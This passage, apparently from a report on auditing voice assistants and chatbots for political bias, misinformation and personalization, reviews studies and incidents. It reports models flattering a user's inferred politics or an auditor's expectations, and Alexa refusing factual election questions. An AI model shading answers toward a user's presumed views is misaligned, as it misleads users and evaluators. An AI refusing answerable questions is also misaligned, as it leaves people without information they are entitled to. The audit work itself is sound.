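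Full Fact puts the claim and the verdict in separate boxes, and tags both so that search engines can recognize them. Its best guess is that Alexa read out the claim without the verdict. This is more plausible because Google Assistant made the same mistake about the Northern Lights when a tester asked specifically what Full Fact said. Amazon agreed that the answers were incorrect and said it was working on the problem, but did not explain the cause.

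Two of the false answers concerned boycotts of Israel. A rater looking for slant might well have scored them as hostile to Israel, but the likely cause was the layout of a web page. Alexa would presumably have garbled a rumor favorable to Israel in the same way.

Auditors therefore have to open each source they log and check that it supports the answer and applies where the listener lives. Greussing, Jonas and Taddicken (2025), in *Voice-Based Assistants as Intermediaries for Sociopolitical Issues*, asked 803 regular users of voice assistants in Germany what would matter to them if an assistant answered questions about climate change, COVID-19 or politics. They rated the importance of hearing the sources at 5.3 out of 7, and of hearing what is uncertain at 5.2. Yet listeners in the first Tübingen experiment found answers without a source just as credible as answers with a good one, so auditors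 can't rely on users' reactions instead of checking the sources.

### Would the other candidate get the same answer?

On 3 September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, a video spread on X of a woman asking Alexa why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa replied that it could not promote a candidate. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, Alexa called her "a strong candidate with a proven track record of accomplishments".

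The woman had used a mirrored prompt, which is useful because people can judge the results without agreeing on what a fair answer to the question would be. Someone who thinks a smart speaker should give reasons to vote for candidates can object to this pair of answers, and so can someone who thinks it should stay out of politics.

Reporters then tried it themselves. Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa gives starkly different answers* quotes three refusals when Alexa was asked about Trump and three endorsements of Harris, all worded differently. One endorsement praised her as a woman of color who had overcome obstacles, and another stressed her "tough on crime" approach. The reporters got this split on several speaker models, including the Echo Dot and the Echo Pop. On the Echo Show, which has a screen, Alexa endorsed neither candidate. It answered the Trump question with the date of the 2020 election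 and the Harris question by saying it didn't know who would win Alaska.

AllSides (2024), a site that compares news coverage from left and right, confirmed the imbalance but could not always reproduce it. It found examples of Alexa giving reasons to vote for either candidate and of Alexa refusing for both. So Alexa only tended to give the Harris answers, and none of these outlets measured how often it did. Asking about each candidate 20 times on two kinds of speaker would have taken one evening at the pace of the 2019 audit.

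Amazon called the answers "an error that was quickly fixed". According to internal documents described in the Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024), they came from Info LLM, a component that Amazon added in late 2023 to make Alexa more accurate. The name apparently refers to a large language model. Alexa at first made fewer errors on political questions after the upgrade.

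Republicans in Congress wanted a fuller account. Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon's chief executive the day after the video and put the company "on notice" (Graham, 2024). Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, asked how Amazon had generated the Harris answer, how long the error had lasted and whether Alexa also refused to give reasons to vote for other politicians, according to Fox Business' *Rep. Jim Jordan requests Amazon briefing over Alexa's Trump censorship*.

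Amazon then briefed the committee's staff. One unnamed person familiar with the briefing told Fox Business (*Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*) that Alexa relied on manual overrides, a form of scripted reply. Amazon had written them for Trump and Biden but not for Harris, because so few people asked about her. From 21 July, when she entered the race, to 2 September, users asked for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for reasons to vote for Harris 225 times.

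The leaked documents and the briefing are consistent with each other. The language model could apparently write a case for a candidate on request, and employees had blocked such answers only for the names that users asked about most. The override for Biden is the best evidence against deliberate favoritism, since a company trying to help the Democrats had little reason to block answers that favored their candidate. Still, this part of the account depends on one anonymous source relaying what Amazon said about itself. If the figure of 225 is right, Alexa made its case for Harris at most 225 times before the video appeared, while the video itself got millions of views.

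An outsider could have tested Amazon's explanation by asking about more people. If the cause was an incomplete list of blocked names, Alexa should also have given reasons to vote for the Republican running mate, J.D. Vance, and for minor candidates such as Jill Stein, whereas a partisan filter would have let through only Democrats. Mirrored prompts about an election should therefore cover every candidate, including minor ones, and should also ask for reasons not to vote for each. When a user asked why one should *not* vote for Trump, Alexa offered several reasons, and Amazon's staff had to block that answer separately.

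### How much difference is normal?

A pair of answers is easy to score when the assistant refuses a question about one candidate and praises the other. Most pairs are harder to score because two long answers from a language model always differ somewhat, whatever the subject. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) developed a way to account for this in *Poli-Bias*. They worked with experts in international law to write 61 scenarios in which one country commits a crime against another, such as a war crime or an act of aggression, and then swapped the two countries. They asked seven models to classify the act, rate its severity, and defend each side in turn.

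A judge model compared the two answers in each pair on five criteria, such as loaded wording and where the blame fell. It scored each criterion from 0 to 3, so a pair could score up to 15. The researchers ran the same scenarios with invented countries and with pairs like France and Germany that have no recent conflict. These controls show how uneven a model's answers are when there is little political reason for them to be uneven.

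All seven models treated countries in conflict or tension less evenly than the controls. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B did worst, averaging 4.96 against 2.85 for its controls, a gap of 2.11 points. More than half of its apparent bias was therefore also present for countries not in conflict or tension. The gap for Google's Gemma-4-31B was only 0.50.

A household audit can borrow the idea with little extra work. Alongside the questions about real candidates, auditors can ask a smart speaker to compare two invented candidates for mayor, or ask it the same question about one candidate twice. Any difference between those answers sets a baseline, and only a difference beyond that baseline counts as slant.

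### Repeating a false claim

Alexa+ did well in a February 2026 test of its responses to false claims. In *Risky AI*, Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested Alexa+, OpenAI's ChatGPT Voice and Google's Gemini Live for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 20 false claims from NewsGuard's database, five each about health, US politics, world news and foreign disinformation, and presented each claim in three styles, for a total of 60 prompts per product. An innocent prompt asked whether the claim was true, a leading prompt assumed it was true and asked why or how it had happened, and a malign prompt asked for a script that narrated it as fact.

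| False claims repeated | Alexa+ | ChatGPT Voice | Gemini Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts (60) | 0 | 13 | 14 |
| Malign prompts only (20) | 0 | 9 or 10 | 10 or 9 |
| Foreign disinformation (15) | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Health (15) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is uncertain because the article is inconsistent. Its opening gives the failure rate on malign prompts as 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini, and its body swaps the two. With 20 prompts each, the difference is one answer.

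In response to malign prompts, ChatGPT and Gemini both made a radio-style segment about the children of Ukrainian oligarchs dying in a fire at a Swiss ski resort, although no Ukrainians were known to be among the victims. Few people ask a kitchen speaker for a fake news bulletin. Without the malign prompts, the two products together failed 8 times in 80, or 10%. This rate is closer to what a household might encounter, although the leading prompts still push harder than a neutral question.

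Alexa+ failed on none of the 60 prompts, but its true failure rate could still be several percent or more. If an assistant fails on a share *p* of prompts, and the prompts are independent, the chance of 60 clean answers is (1 − *p*)^60. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so the audit rules out failure rates above roughly 5% with 95% confidence. But the audit used three wordings of each of 20 claims, and a filter that catches a claim in one wording will often catch it in the other two. Abboud and colleagues had the same problem with pairs written from one scenario, and they calculated their margins of error by resampling whole scenarios. If the 20 claims are the real unit here, the upper bound rises to about 14%. An assistant that failed on one false claim in ten would still have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the whole audit.

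The bound also covers only claims like those in the database, which NewsGuard had already identified as false. It provides little evidence about new rumors, such as one that started an hour earlier on election night.

The gap between the products is much less likely to be due to chance. If Alexa+ and ChatGPT were equally prone to fail on malign prompts, a split of nine failures to none would occur only about once in 800 such comparisons.

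The cause of the gap is unclear. Leila Rouhi, an Amazon vice president, told NewsGuard that Alexa+ draws on news partners including the Associated Press, Reuters, the *New York Times* and more than 200 local newspapers. She also credited guardrails and continual testing. NewsGuard credits accurate news sources in the article's subheading, but acknowledges in the text that the companies disclose too little to explain the differences. The three products differ in dozens of ways, so comparing them can't show that licensed news caused the gap. NewsGuard also sells data on the reliability of news sources, so it has a commercial interest in that explanation, though the explanation may still be right.

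An auditor could add a simple control by asking Alexa+ for a radio segment about a *true* story. If it refused that too, its perfect score on the malign prompts might only mean that it doesn't write radio scripts.

NewsGuard's raters distinguished between debunking a claim, failing to respond to it and repeating it, but the published results also omit this detail and give only the rate of repetition. An assistant that only apologized in response to all 60 prompts would therefore have scored zero, as Alexa+ did. Blachez and colleagues write that Alexa+ "declined" every time, "often" explaining why the claim was false.

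Other tests report much higher failure rates, partly because they count more things as failures. The company Forum AI put over 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error, so more than half of the failing answers contained no factual errors.

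### When is a refusal neutral?

After Amazon's repair in September 2024, Alexa refused to give reasons to vote for either Harris or Trump. Abboud and colleagues would score this as even treatment, because they count a refusal as bias only when it happens for just one side of a pair. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) is stricter and counts any refusal to answer a political question without a valid justification as a form of bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports a separate score for refusals.

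The rule used by Abboud and colleagues seems right for requests to make the case for a candidate. A smart speaker that declines for every candidate gives the voter no more information about one than another. Declining may still hurt an unknown challenger more than a famous incumbent, since people need less help finding out about the incumbent, but no test of Alexa has measured this effect.

The rule doesn't work for questions of fact, because an assistant that refuses all questions about election fraud treats both parties alike but fails both. After the Post told Amazon about the "stolen election" answers in 2023, Alexa began answering the questions the reporters had flagged with "I'm sorry, I'm not able to answer that." Refusing is better than repeating the lie, but the question of whether Trump won Pennsylvania in 2020 has an answer, and a listener who has already heard the rumor hears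 nothing to correct it.

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, also counts a reply as a refusal if it discusses abortion at length without taking a position, because the user asked for one. This would be a harsh standard for a household speaker, where a short account of both sides may be the best possible answer. But other audits record a refusal only when a model openly declines, so they miss replies like this.

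Dropping refusals like missing data can be worse than using any of these definitions. In Timoneda's experiment, Claude gave strongly conservative users a position on abortion 35% of the time and almost never gave one to anyone else. An auditor who kept only those answers would measure Claude's slant almost entirely from one group of users, and would miss that Claude rarely gave the other groups a position.

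Timoneda's control question was whether pineapple belongs on pizza. All six systems in the experiment went along with the user's opinion on that, so a general inability to take sides could not explain their restraint about abortion. The question would work just as well on a smart speaker, because an assistant that gives its view of pineapple but declines to discuss abortion has a policy about abortion, regardless of who wrote that policy.

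### Why value questionnaires work badly aloud

Researchers who want a single score for a model's politics usually give it a questionnaire. The best known is the Political Compass Test, in which respondents must agree or disagree with 62 statements. Timoneda cites a study that put 25 of 26 models in the test's left-libertarian quadrant, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 Swiss referendums. If questionnaire scores don't predict how a model votes on referendums, they are unlikely to predict how it answers political questions as a household assistant.

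One reason may be that the format reveals that the questions are a test. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six models and changed only a sentence about who was asking. On 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the range fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%.

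Törnberg and Schimmel suspected that the models already assumed the asker leaned left. When they had the models guess who was asking, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. In another test, the models were asked which answer the asker wanted to hear, and they picked the more Democratic option 75% of the time.

This evidence is only suggestive. Törnberg and Schimmel point out that a model's account of what it expects is weak evidence of what produced its answer. They also found that introducing the asker as a university researcher changed almost nothing, which fits their theory but would fit equally well if the models had ignored the introduction. The models also did lean left under the ordinary prompt. Still, the experiment shows that a score depends on the combination of question, format and supposed asker, and no household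 combines these the way a multiple-choice test does.

Removing the fixed options has no predictable effect either. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews earlier research and concludes that forced choices systematically change models' answers compared with open formats, but that studies disagree about the direction of the change. An auditor therefore can't apply a standard correction.

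Reading the items aloud adds other problems. A smart speaker may treat the pause before the options as the end of the question. The letters B, D and E are easy to confuse, so a misheard letter can turn agreement into disagreement. That error is more dangerous than an obvious failure because the recording sounds fine. People also don't ask household assistants, "Do you strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree?" Hardly any research exists on whether these problems matter. As late as October 2025, *Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) described itself as the first systematic study of bias in models that converse by voice.

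A better method for speech is to ask an open question and record whether the answer gives one side or both. The Washington Post did this with chatbots in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning positions in 80% of cases, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Even Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab, gave only left-leaning positions in half. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of cases. Grok gave only a right-leaning position on trans rights, which an overall average would have hidden.

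These results don't apply directly to a smart speaker, whose shorter answers may have room for only one side. The categories also suit some questions better than others, because giving both sides is reasonable for a question about tax rates but is a failure for one about whether the 2020 election was stolen.

Developers' own tests leave out features that matter more for household assistants than for chatbots. OpenAI considers multiple-choice tests too narrow and uses about 500 open questions, with each topic phrased from five political angles. But it tests only text answers and excludes web search, because search involves separate systems for choosing sources. The "stolen election" answers and the false claims credited to Full Fact were failures of source selection, so a test designed this way would have missed them.

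### Can a machine do the scoring?

An audit can produce a thousand answers, and most recent studies use a language model to score them. This works well on some material. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings of news segments correlated at 0.92 with the average rating from three trained human assistants, where 1 is a perfect match. The model agreed with the individual assistants about as well as they agreed with one another.

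Chatbot answers seem to be harder to score. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared the median score of several machine judges with the median of three people on 200 answers and found a correlation of 0.85. Any two of the people correlated at only 0.77 on average, but a median of several raters is less noisy than any one of them, so this doesn't show that the machines are better than people. The machines and the people agreed on whether an answer leaned left, leaned right or was neutral 80.5% of the time.

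*How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports the weakest result, a correlation of 0.63 on 100 answers. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers deliberately chose the condition in which their machine judges disagreed most. Television news contains a lot of openly partisan material, which is easy to rank, while assistants' answers probably bunch near the middle, where small disagreements lower the correlation more. A smart speaker's two bland sentences are likely to be harder to rank.

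AI graders can agree with each other more often than people do and still share a mistake, so their agreement is no substitute for agreement with people. Anthropic tested six models on 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political sides, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5's judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time and another Claude model agreed 94% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. Using a company's model to grade its own products is also an obvious conflict of interest, although Sonnet 4.5 scored Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) slightly higher than either of the two Claude models (95% and 94%).

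Disagreements between two graders are often more informative than the overall score. GPT-5 and Claude differed most in grading Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed, while Claude marked such pairs down. Smart speakers are likely to give many answers of this kind, so an auditor should decide how to score them before starting.

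For a household audit, it seems sensible to have two people score perhaps 100 answers, including plenty of vague ones, without seeing the machine's scores. The audit should also hide the names from the machine where possible. Abboud and colleagues masked the countries in some of their pairs to check whether the machine judge was biased toward any of them, and the scores barely changed.

### Repairs that erase the evidence

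Each fault in Alexa became harder to reproduce soon after someone publicized it. According to the source who described the congressional briefing, Amazon learned of the Harris answers in September 2024 within an hour of the video and blocked them within two. Full Fact found Alexa's false answers on a Tuesday, got Amazon's reply on the Wednesday and could no longer reproduce the answers later that day.

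The repair is good for users, but it prevents later tests from reproducing the original behavior. VERIFY, a fact-checking service for local US television stations, tested several Echo devices on 6 September 2024, three days after the video. Alexa gave the same refusal for both candidates. VERIFY still concluded that the viral claim was true, because it had Amazon's admission and other outlets' reports. Without the admission, a careful test that week would have seemed to refute a true story. The repair also makes it hard to interpret the inconsistent results that AllSides reported. Some may have come from ordinary variation and others from devices that Amazon had already fixed, and only recordings with exact times could show which.

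Partial repairs are even more misleading. In 2023, Amazon blocked the questions that the Post had flagged, but other questions about the 2020 election continued to produce claims of fraud. A researcher who retested Alexa with only the questions printed in the newspaper would have seen the effect of Amazon's response to the article and missed the remaining errors. Alexa's answers also changed over time. By June 2024, it was struggling to say who won in 2020, a question it had answered correctly the previous autumn, and was offering old polling data instead.

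An auditor can protect against this by waiting to contact the provider until the recordings are finished and a second team has repeated a sample of them. An auditor with 40 questions that Alexa failed could also send Amazon 20, keep 20 similar ones secret, and repeat all 40 a week later. If only the answers to the disclosed questions have improved, Amazon has patched them individually, but if both halves have improved equally, it has probably fixed the underlying cause.

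While an auditor holds questions back for a retest, households go on hearing the wrong answers. That is tolerable when the dispute is about an answer's tone. But if a speaker gives the wrong polling date in election week, the auditor should report everything immediately and give up the retest.

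## How can personalization be told apart from chance?

If a husband and wife ask the same smart speaker about tariffs and hear different answers, the speaker may have tailored its answers to them, or the answers may differ by chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, and their answers vary even when that randomness is set to zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of repeated runs at that setting with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. With the randomness set to 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

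An auditor has to show that answers to two people differ more than two answers to the same person. This is difficult. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that researchers at MIT thought it too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias in chatbots, because they were still working out how to analyze their data rigorously.

Auditors of search engines faced this problem first. For *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017), Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues had 200 people run the same searches on Google and 100 on Bing. Some results differed for reasons unrelated to the user, such as an update between two searches or a company experiment. After accounting for these, the researchers attributed differences in 11.7% of Google's results and 15.8% of Bing's to personalization. They also found that one search could affect the next.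 Searching for "urban outfitters" right after "hawaii" brought up the clothing chain's Hawaiian stores, even though the request came from Boston. This matters for audits of shared speakers, where the previous question may have come from someone else.

### The Princeton memory audit

A Princeton University team tested ChatGPT's memory from 31 October to 3 November 2026, in the last days before the US midterm elections (Algorithms+Elections Project, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Participants first answered a survey about their politics, which the researchers did not share with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent questions through their own accounts, so the answers could draw on anything ChatGPT had stored from earlier conversations.

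The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The questions covered candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice, such as whom to choose in Texas if the cost of living matters most. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the slant of every answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to the Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to the Republicans). Each model received the four answers to a question together, in random order and without labels showing which had used memory.

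Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations (about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale) more than chance variation could explain. Turning memory on also moved answers 0.10 standard deviations toward the participant's own party. The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 voting-advice answers. Both came with memory on, but that would happen by chance about one time in four.

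The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasized, because the team found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to a passage quoted by Tameez (2026).

A tenth of a point is a small average shift, but it could mean that one answer in ten moves by a full point, or that one in thirty moves by three. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got a neutral answer (0) without memory and an answer recommending the Democratic candidate (−3) with it. A Republican in Ohio who asked about drug costs got −1.5 without memory and 0 with it, so the answer moved toward the user's party and became more balanced. The project's summary calls its main result "more partisan slant", but the calculation measures how far apart the answers are, not how far they are from neutral.

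### The calculation

Call the slant scores of the two answers with memory P₁ and P₂, and those of the two without memory T₁ and T₂. The memory effect is the mean gap between answers with and without memory, minus the mean gap between answers in the same setting:

effect = (|P₁ − T₁| + |P₁ − T₂| + |P₂ − T₁| + |P₂ − T₂|) / 4 − (|P₁ − P₂| + |T₁ − T₂|) / 2

| Scores with memory | Scores without memory | Mean gap between settings | Mean gap within settings | Effect |
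|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0 | −1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1, +1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +2, −2 | 0, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, the four gaps between settings are 2, 1, 1 and 0, which average 1. But the two answers within each setting also differ by 1, so none of the gap can be attributed to memory. In the second row, the answers within each setting agree, so the whole gap of 1 counts as an effect.

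The project describes its baseline in two ways. Its diagram subtracts the gap between answers in the same setting, as above, while its summary mentions only the gap between two answers *without* memory. The second baseline would give the third row an effect of 2 instead of 0, and the two baselines give different results whenever memory makes answers more erratic. A full report should specify which one produced the 0.12.

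Four answers from one user are very weak evidence of personalization. Suppose memory makes no difference and a user's four answers score +1, +1, 0 and 0. There are three ways to divide them into two pairs. Pairing the equal scores gives an effect of 1, and the other two ways give −0.5 each. The three effects average to zero, as they do for any four scores, so chance cancels out over many users. But this user would still show an effect of 1 a third of the time. An auditor who picked the household with the most striking result from a panel would very likely be picking a result produced by chance.

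The formula ignores the direction of a gap, so the team needed a separate measure of whether answers moved toward the user's party. The evidence for this movement is weaker (p < 0.05, against p < 0.001 for the overall effect), but the result is more informative. Memory might change all answers slightly for some technical reason, but that would be unlikely to push Democrats' and Republicans' answers in opposite directions.

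These results are preliminary, and the team warns that the numbers may change. Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a repost dated 18 November, has the same figures and warning. The true effect of personalization could be larger. With memory off, a model can often still see the user's full name, rough location and usage data, so the "off" answers were not entirely impersonal. Participants could hide any part of an answer before sharing it, and they may have hidden the most personal parts. But if an answer mentioned the user's job, a judge could tell which setting it came from, which could have influenced the ratings.

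All of this evidence comes from typed chat in one country. Nobody has run this test on a smart speaker, where answers are shorter and a change of emphasis could matter more.

### Which memories matter?

Real accounts contain too many memories for an auditor to tell which one changed an answer. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, therefore built an agent in which he could change a single sentence. He gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the midterms, each with the same ten search results. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from the center and three from the right, and the tenth contained a false or conspiratorial claim. Just before the question, the agent received either no memory or one of nine short ones, such as "The user identifies as a Republican." Ten repeats of every combination made 3,000 trials. Hagar matched each trial with a memory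 to one without, keeping the model, question and order of results the same.

One of the nine memories, that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, was a placebo. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of excessive personalization, found that adding memory made answers more deferential for all kinds of users, so merely having a memory may change an answer regardless of its content. That benchmark also told the models to act as the user's friend, which probably added to the deference. In Hagar's test, the houseplant memory had no detectable effect.

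Several other memories changed the cited sources by more than chance would likely explain. When a memory named a publisher that the user likes, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. The Republican memory shifted those sources to the right, roughly equivalent to replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every five answers. The Democratic memory produced a smaller shift to the left that could have been chance, perhaps because the sources already leaned left without any memory. Memories that the user was a professor, an occupation that leans Democratic, or a real estate broker, one that leans Republican, had no significant effect.

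The most worrying memory described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election. It raised citations of the false or conspiratorial articles by 6.3 points on average, but the effect varied widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 went from citing them in 24% of answers to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited them. A citation isn't necessarily an endorsement, but listeners might hear a claim from a smart speaker without the context they need to judge it.

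Hagar found clear changes in sources, while the Princeton team found no substantial ones. The most likely reason is that Hagar put a blunt sentence right before the question, where it can strongly affect the answer, while a real account holds months of recipes and work emails. Hagar also tested an agent that no one has at home. His experiment shows that a memory can change the sources, but the Princeton audit is better evidence of the usual effect.

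### Giving a speaker a history

An outside auditor can't insert a sentence into the text that Alexa's model receives. The nearest substitute is to set up a test persona, which is an account or device with a planned history, and compare it with an account or device that has a different history or none.

Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, used this method to find out what happens to the data from Amazon's speakers. They gave each of nine Echos a different interest, including fashion, dating, health and religion. Each Echo had its own Amazon account and internet address, all in the same area. They installed the 50 most-reviewed voice apps for its interest category, then used a synthetic voice to talk to the apps. A tenth "vanilla" Echo got no apps and no conversation.

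The researchers then looked for traces of these histories in network traffic and advertising bids. They recorded the speakers' traffic with a custom router. The traffic was encrypted, so they could see which companies received data but not what the data contained. They also visited websites while logged in to each account and recorded how much advertisers bid to show an ad. Advertisers tend to pay more for people they know something about, so a higher bid suggests that the history has reached the advertiser.

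Installing the apps made no discernible difference. After the conversations, six of the nine personas attracted significantly higher bids than the vanilla persona, and some bids were as much as 30 times the vanilla average. The religion persona, the most relevant to politics, attracted an average bid about twice that of the vanilla persona. Yet when the researchers asked Amazon for the advertising interests it had inferred for the religion persona, they received none. An auditor who relied on Amazon's records would have concluded that the religious history had no effect.

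The study had only one vanilla Echo, so it could not measure how much two blank devices differ. The matching bids before the conversations partly make up for this. A political audit should still use at least two devices for every history, including the blank one. It should also correct for the number of comparisons, as Iqbal and colleagues did. Nine personas and ten political topics make 90 comparisons, and four or five would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

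Later work used more accounts. In *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) put 24,530 queries to Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri over 20 months and checked which labels the companies attached to each account. In the main round, every persona had ten accounts, each with a new phone number. Google labeled 195 of 200 new, unused accounts "homeowner" and "not a parent" within a week. Without these blank controls, the "homeowner" label on a persona that asked about mortgages would have looked like a result of its questions.

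Google did learn from some conversations. It correctly relabeled 80% of the accounts that asked questions typical of renters, but none of those that asked questions typical of parents. Alexa assigned no interests to accounts that only asked questions, but it assigned the right interests to every account that gave shopping-type commands, such as adding a product to a list. The team found no profiling by Siri.

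The study examined advertising labels from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't show that asking Alexa about politics leaves no trace. Amazon now advertises Alexa+ news summaries based on the user's interests. The study is more useful for deciding how long to wait before testing. Google took 18 days on average to produce the labels and Alexa almost 8, so an auditor who tests a persona the day after building it may be testing it before the device has built a profile.

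An assistant may not remember a political view even when the user states it directly. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes an attempt to give two ChatGPT accounts opposing political views. ChatGPT at first saved nothing, then needed eight prompts to save one persona's view on abortion, though it saved other views on the first try. It never saved some opposing views. An auditor therefore has to check that the assistant saved the intended history before interpreting a null result.

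Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested separately whether ten AI browser assistants could infer facts about a user and whether they then used those facts in their answers. The researchers hinted at five facts, such as the user's age and wealth. Four assistants inferred and used all five, while Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong signs of doing either. An auditor could apply the same approach to a smart speaker by mentioning a favorite talk-radio host, asking a week later what the user likes to listen to, and only then asking about immigration.

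### Several people, one speaker

Each account in the Princeton audit belonged to one person, but a kitchen speaker may serve a whole family and its guests, and it may not be able to tell them apart. Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?* explains that family members need separate profiles on the same Alexa account to be treated individually. If a user also sets up voice ID, the assistant can recognize them and choose music based on their own taste instead of the household's combined listening.

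Some personalization is harmless but could mislead an auditor. According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, the news briefing can skip stories that a recognized user has already heard. If one spouse listens at seven and both listen at eight, they will get different news at eight for reasons unrelated to their politics. The auditor also has to control who is in the room. Amazon's *What Is Personal Presence Detection with Alexa+?* describes how some displays recognize household members by sight and start a routine, such as turning on the lights. It is unknown whether one person's silent presence can affect another's answer, but it's easy to keep everyone else out during a test.

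Voice profiles create a harder problem because the person's voice and history change together. If a smart speaker treats a conservative grandfather and his progressive granddaughter differently, the cause could be what each has said before or how well the device understands them. To separate these causes, an auditor can assign recorded voice A to the conservative profile and voice B to the progressive one on one Echo, and reverse the voices on a second. If the answers change with the profile rather than the voice, history is the cause, but if they change with the voice, the cause is more likely speech recognition or the sound itself. Asking 20 questions five times in each voice on each device makes 400 questions, which would take five evenings at the pace of the 2019 Alexa audit.

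A guest has no profile, and the music example suggests that the assistant then falls back on the household's shared history. If so, a visitor who asks about a candidate could get an answer fitted to the hosts. The guest's questions might also affect the answers the hosts get later. To test this, an auditor could have an unrecognized voice ask about one party every evening for three weeks and compare the answers the owner gets before and after. The auditor would also need a second device without the guest, because the assistant may change over three weeks anyway. Kirgis and colleagues saw one model's behavior reverse between tests two months apart.

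Adults can create profiles and voice IDs for children. A child may get a refusal where a parent gets an answer, but the cause could be an age filter that treats all children alike. A fair test compares two child profiles with different histories. Auditors can run it without involving a child by using recorded or synthetic voices, although the assistant may not classify an adult's imitation as a child's voice.

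### Personas, households or donated records

Auditors can also recruit real households, as the Princeton team recruited ChatGPT users, or ask for data donation, in which users agree to share their existing interaction records with researchers.

| | Realism | Control | Cost | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test personas | Low: a planned history may resemble nobody's | High: the auditor chooses history, voice and question | Devices, accounts and weeks of waiting | Few risks, as nobody's real life is involved |
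| Recruited households | High for the history, lower for the questions | Medium: same questions, but histories differ in countless ways | Payment, support and dropouts | Answers may reveal stored details about the whole family |
| Data donation | Highest: real questions from real life | Low: hardly any question is repeated | Little per record, but much sorting | Highest risk: recordings may include guests and children |

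Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, give some idea of how far audits using planned histories can differ from what real users see. They paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users $12 an hour to paste questions into their own accounts, and compared the answers with those from the programming interface. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time through the programming interface but only 35% of the time for real users. The researchers also tested simulated users, and those built from a written profile tended to get even more varied answers than real users did, so an audit based on such personas could overstate personalization.

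Not all of the drop from 93% to 35% is personalization. The real users were also using a different product, with its own hidden instructions, and the comparison lacked pairs of answers from the same account, which the Princeton design adds. An auditor can adapt that design to a smart speaker by asking each question twice on the family's device and twice on a new one in the same house. This is less clean than switching memory on and off, because the new device also has a new account. The assistant may also remember the first time it was asked, so the auditor should vary the order from home to home.

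Recruited households will run only a limited number of prompts. Wang, Ho and Koyejo used just 13 because people dropped out of longer surveys, and spoken sessions are slower. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (Seymour, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) found that, of 85 studies with human participants, 94% recruited wholly or mostly from North America and Europe. A panel recruited this way can't show how an assistant treats families elsewhere.

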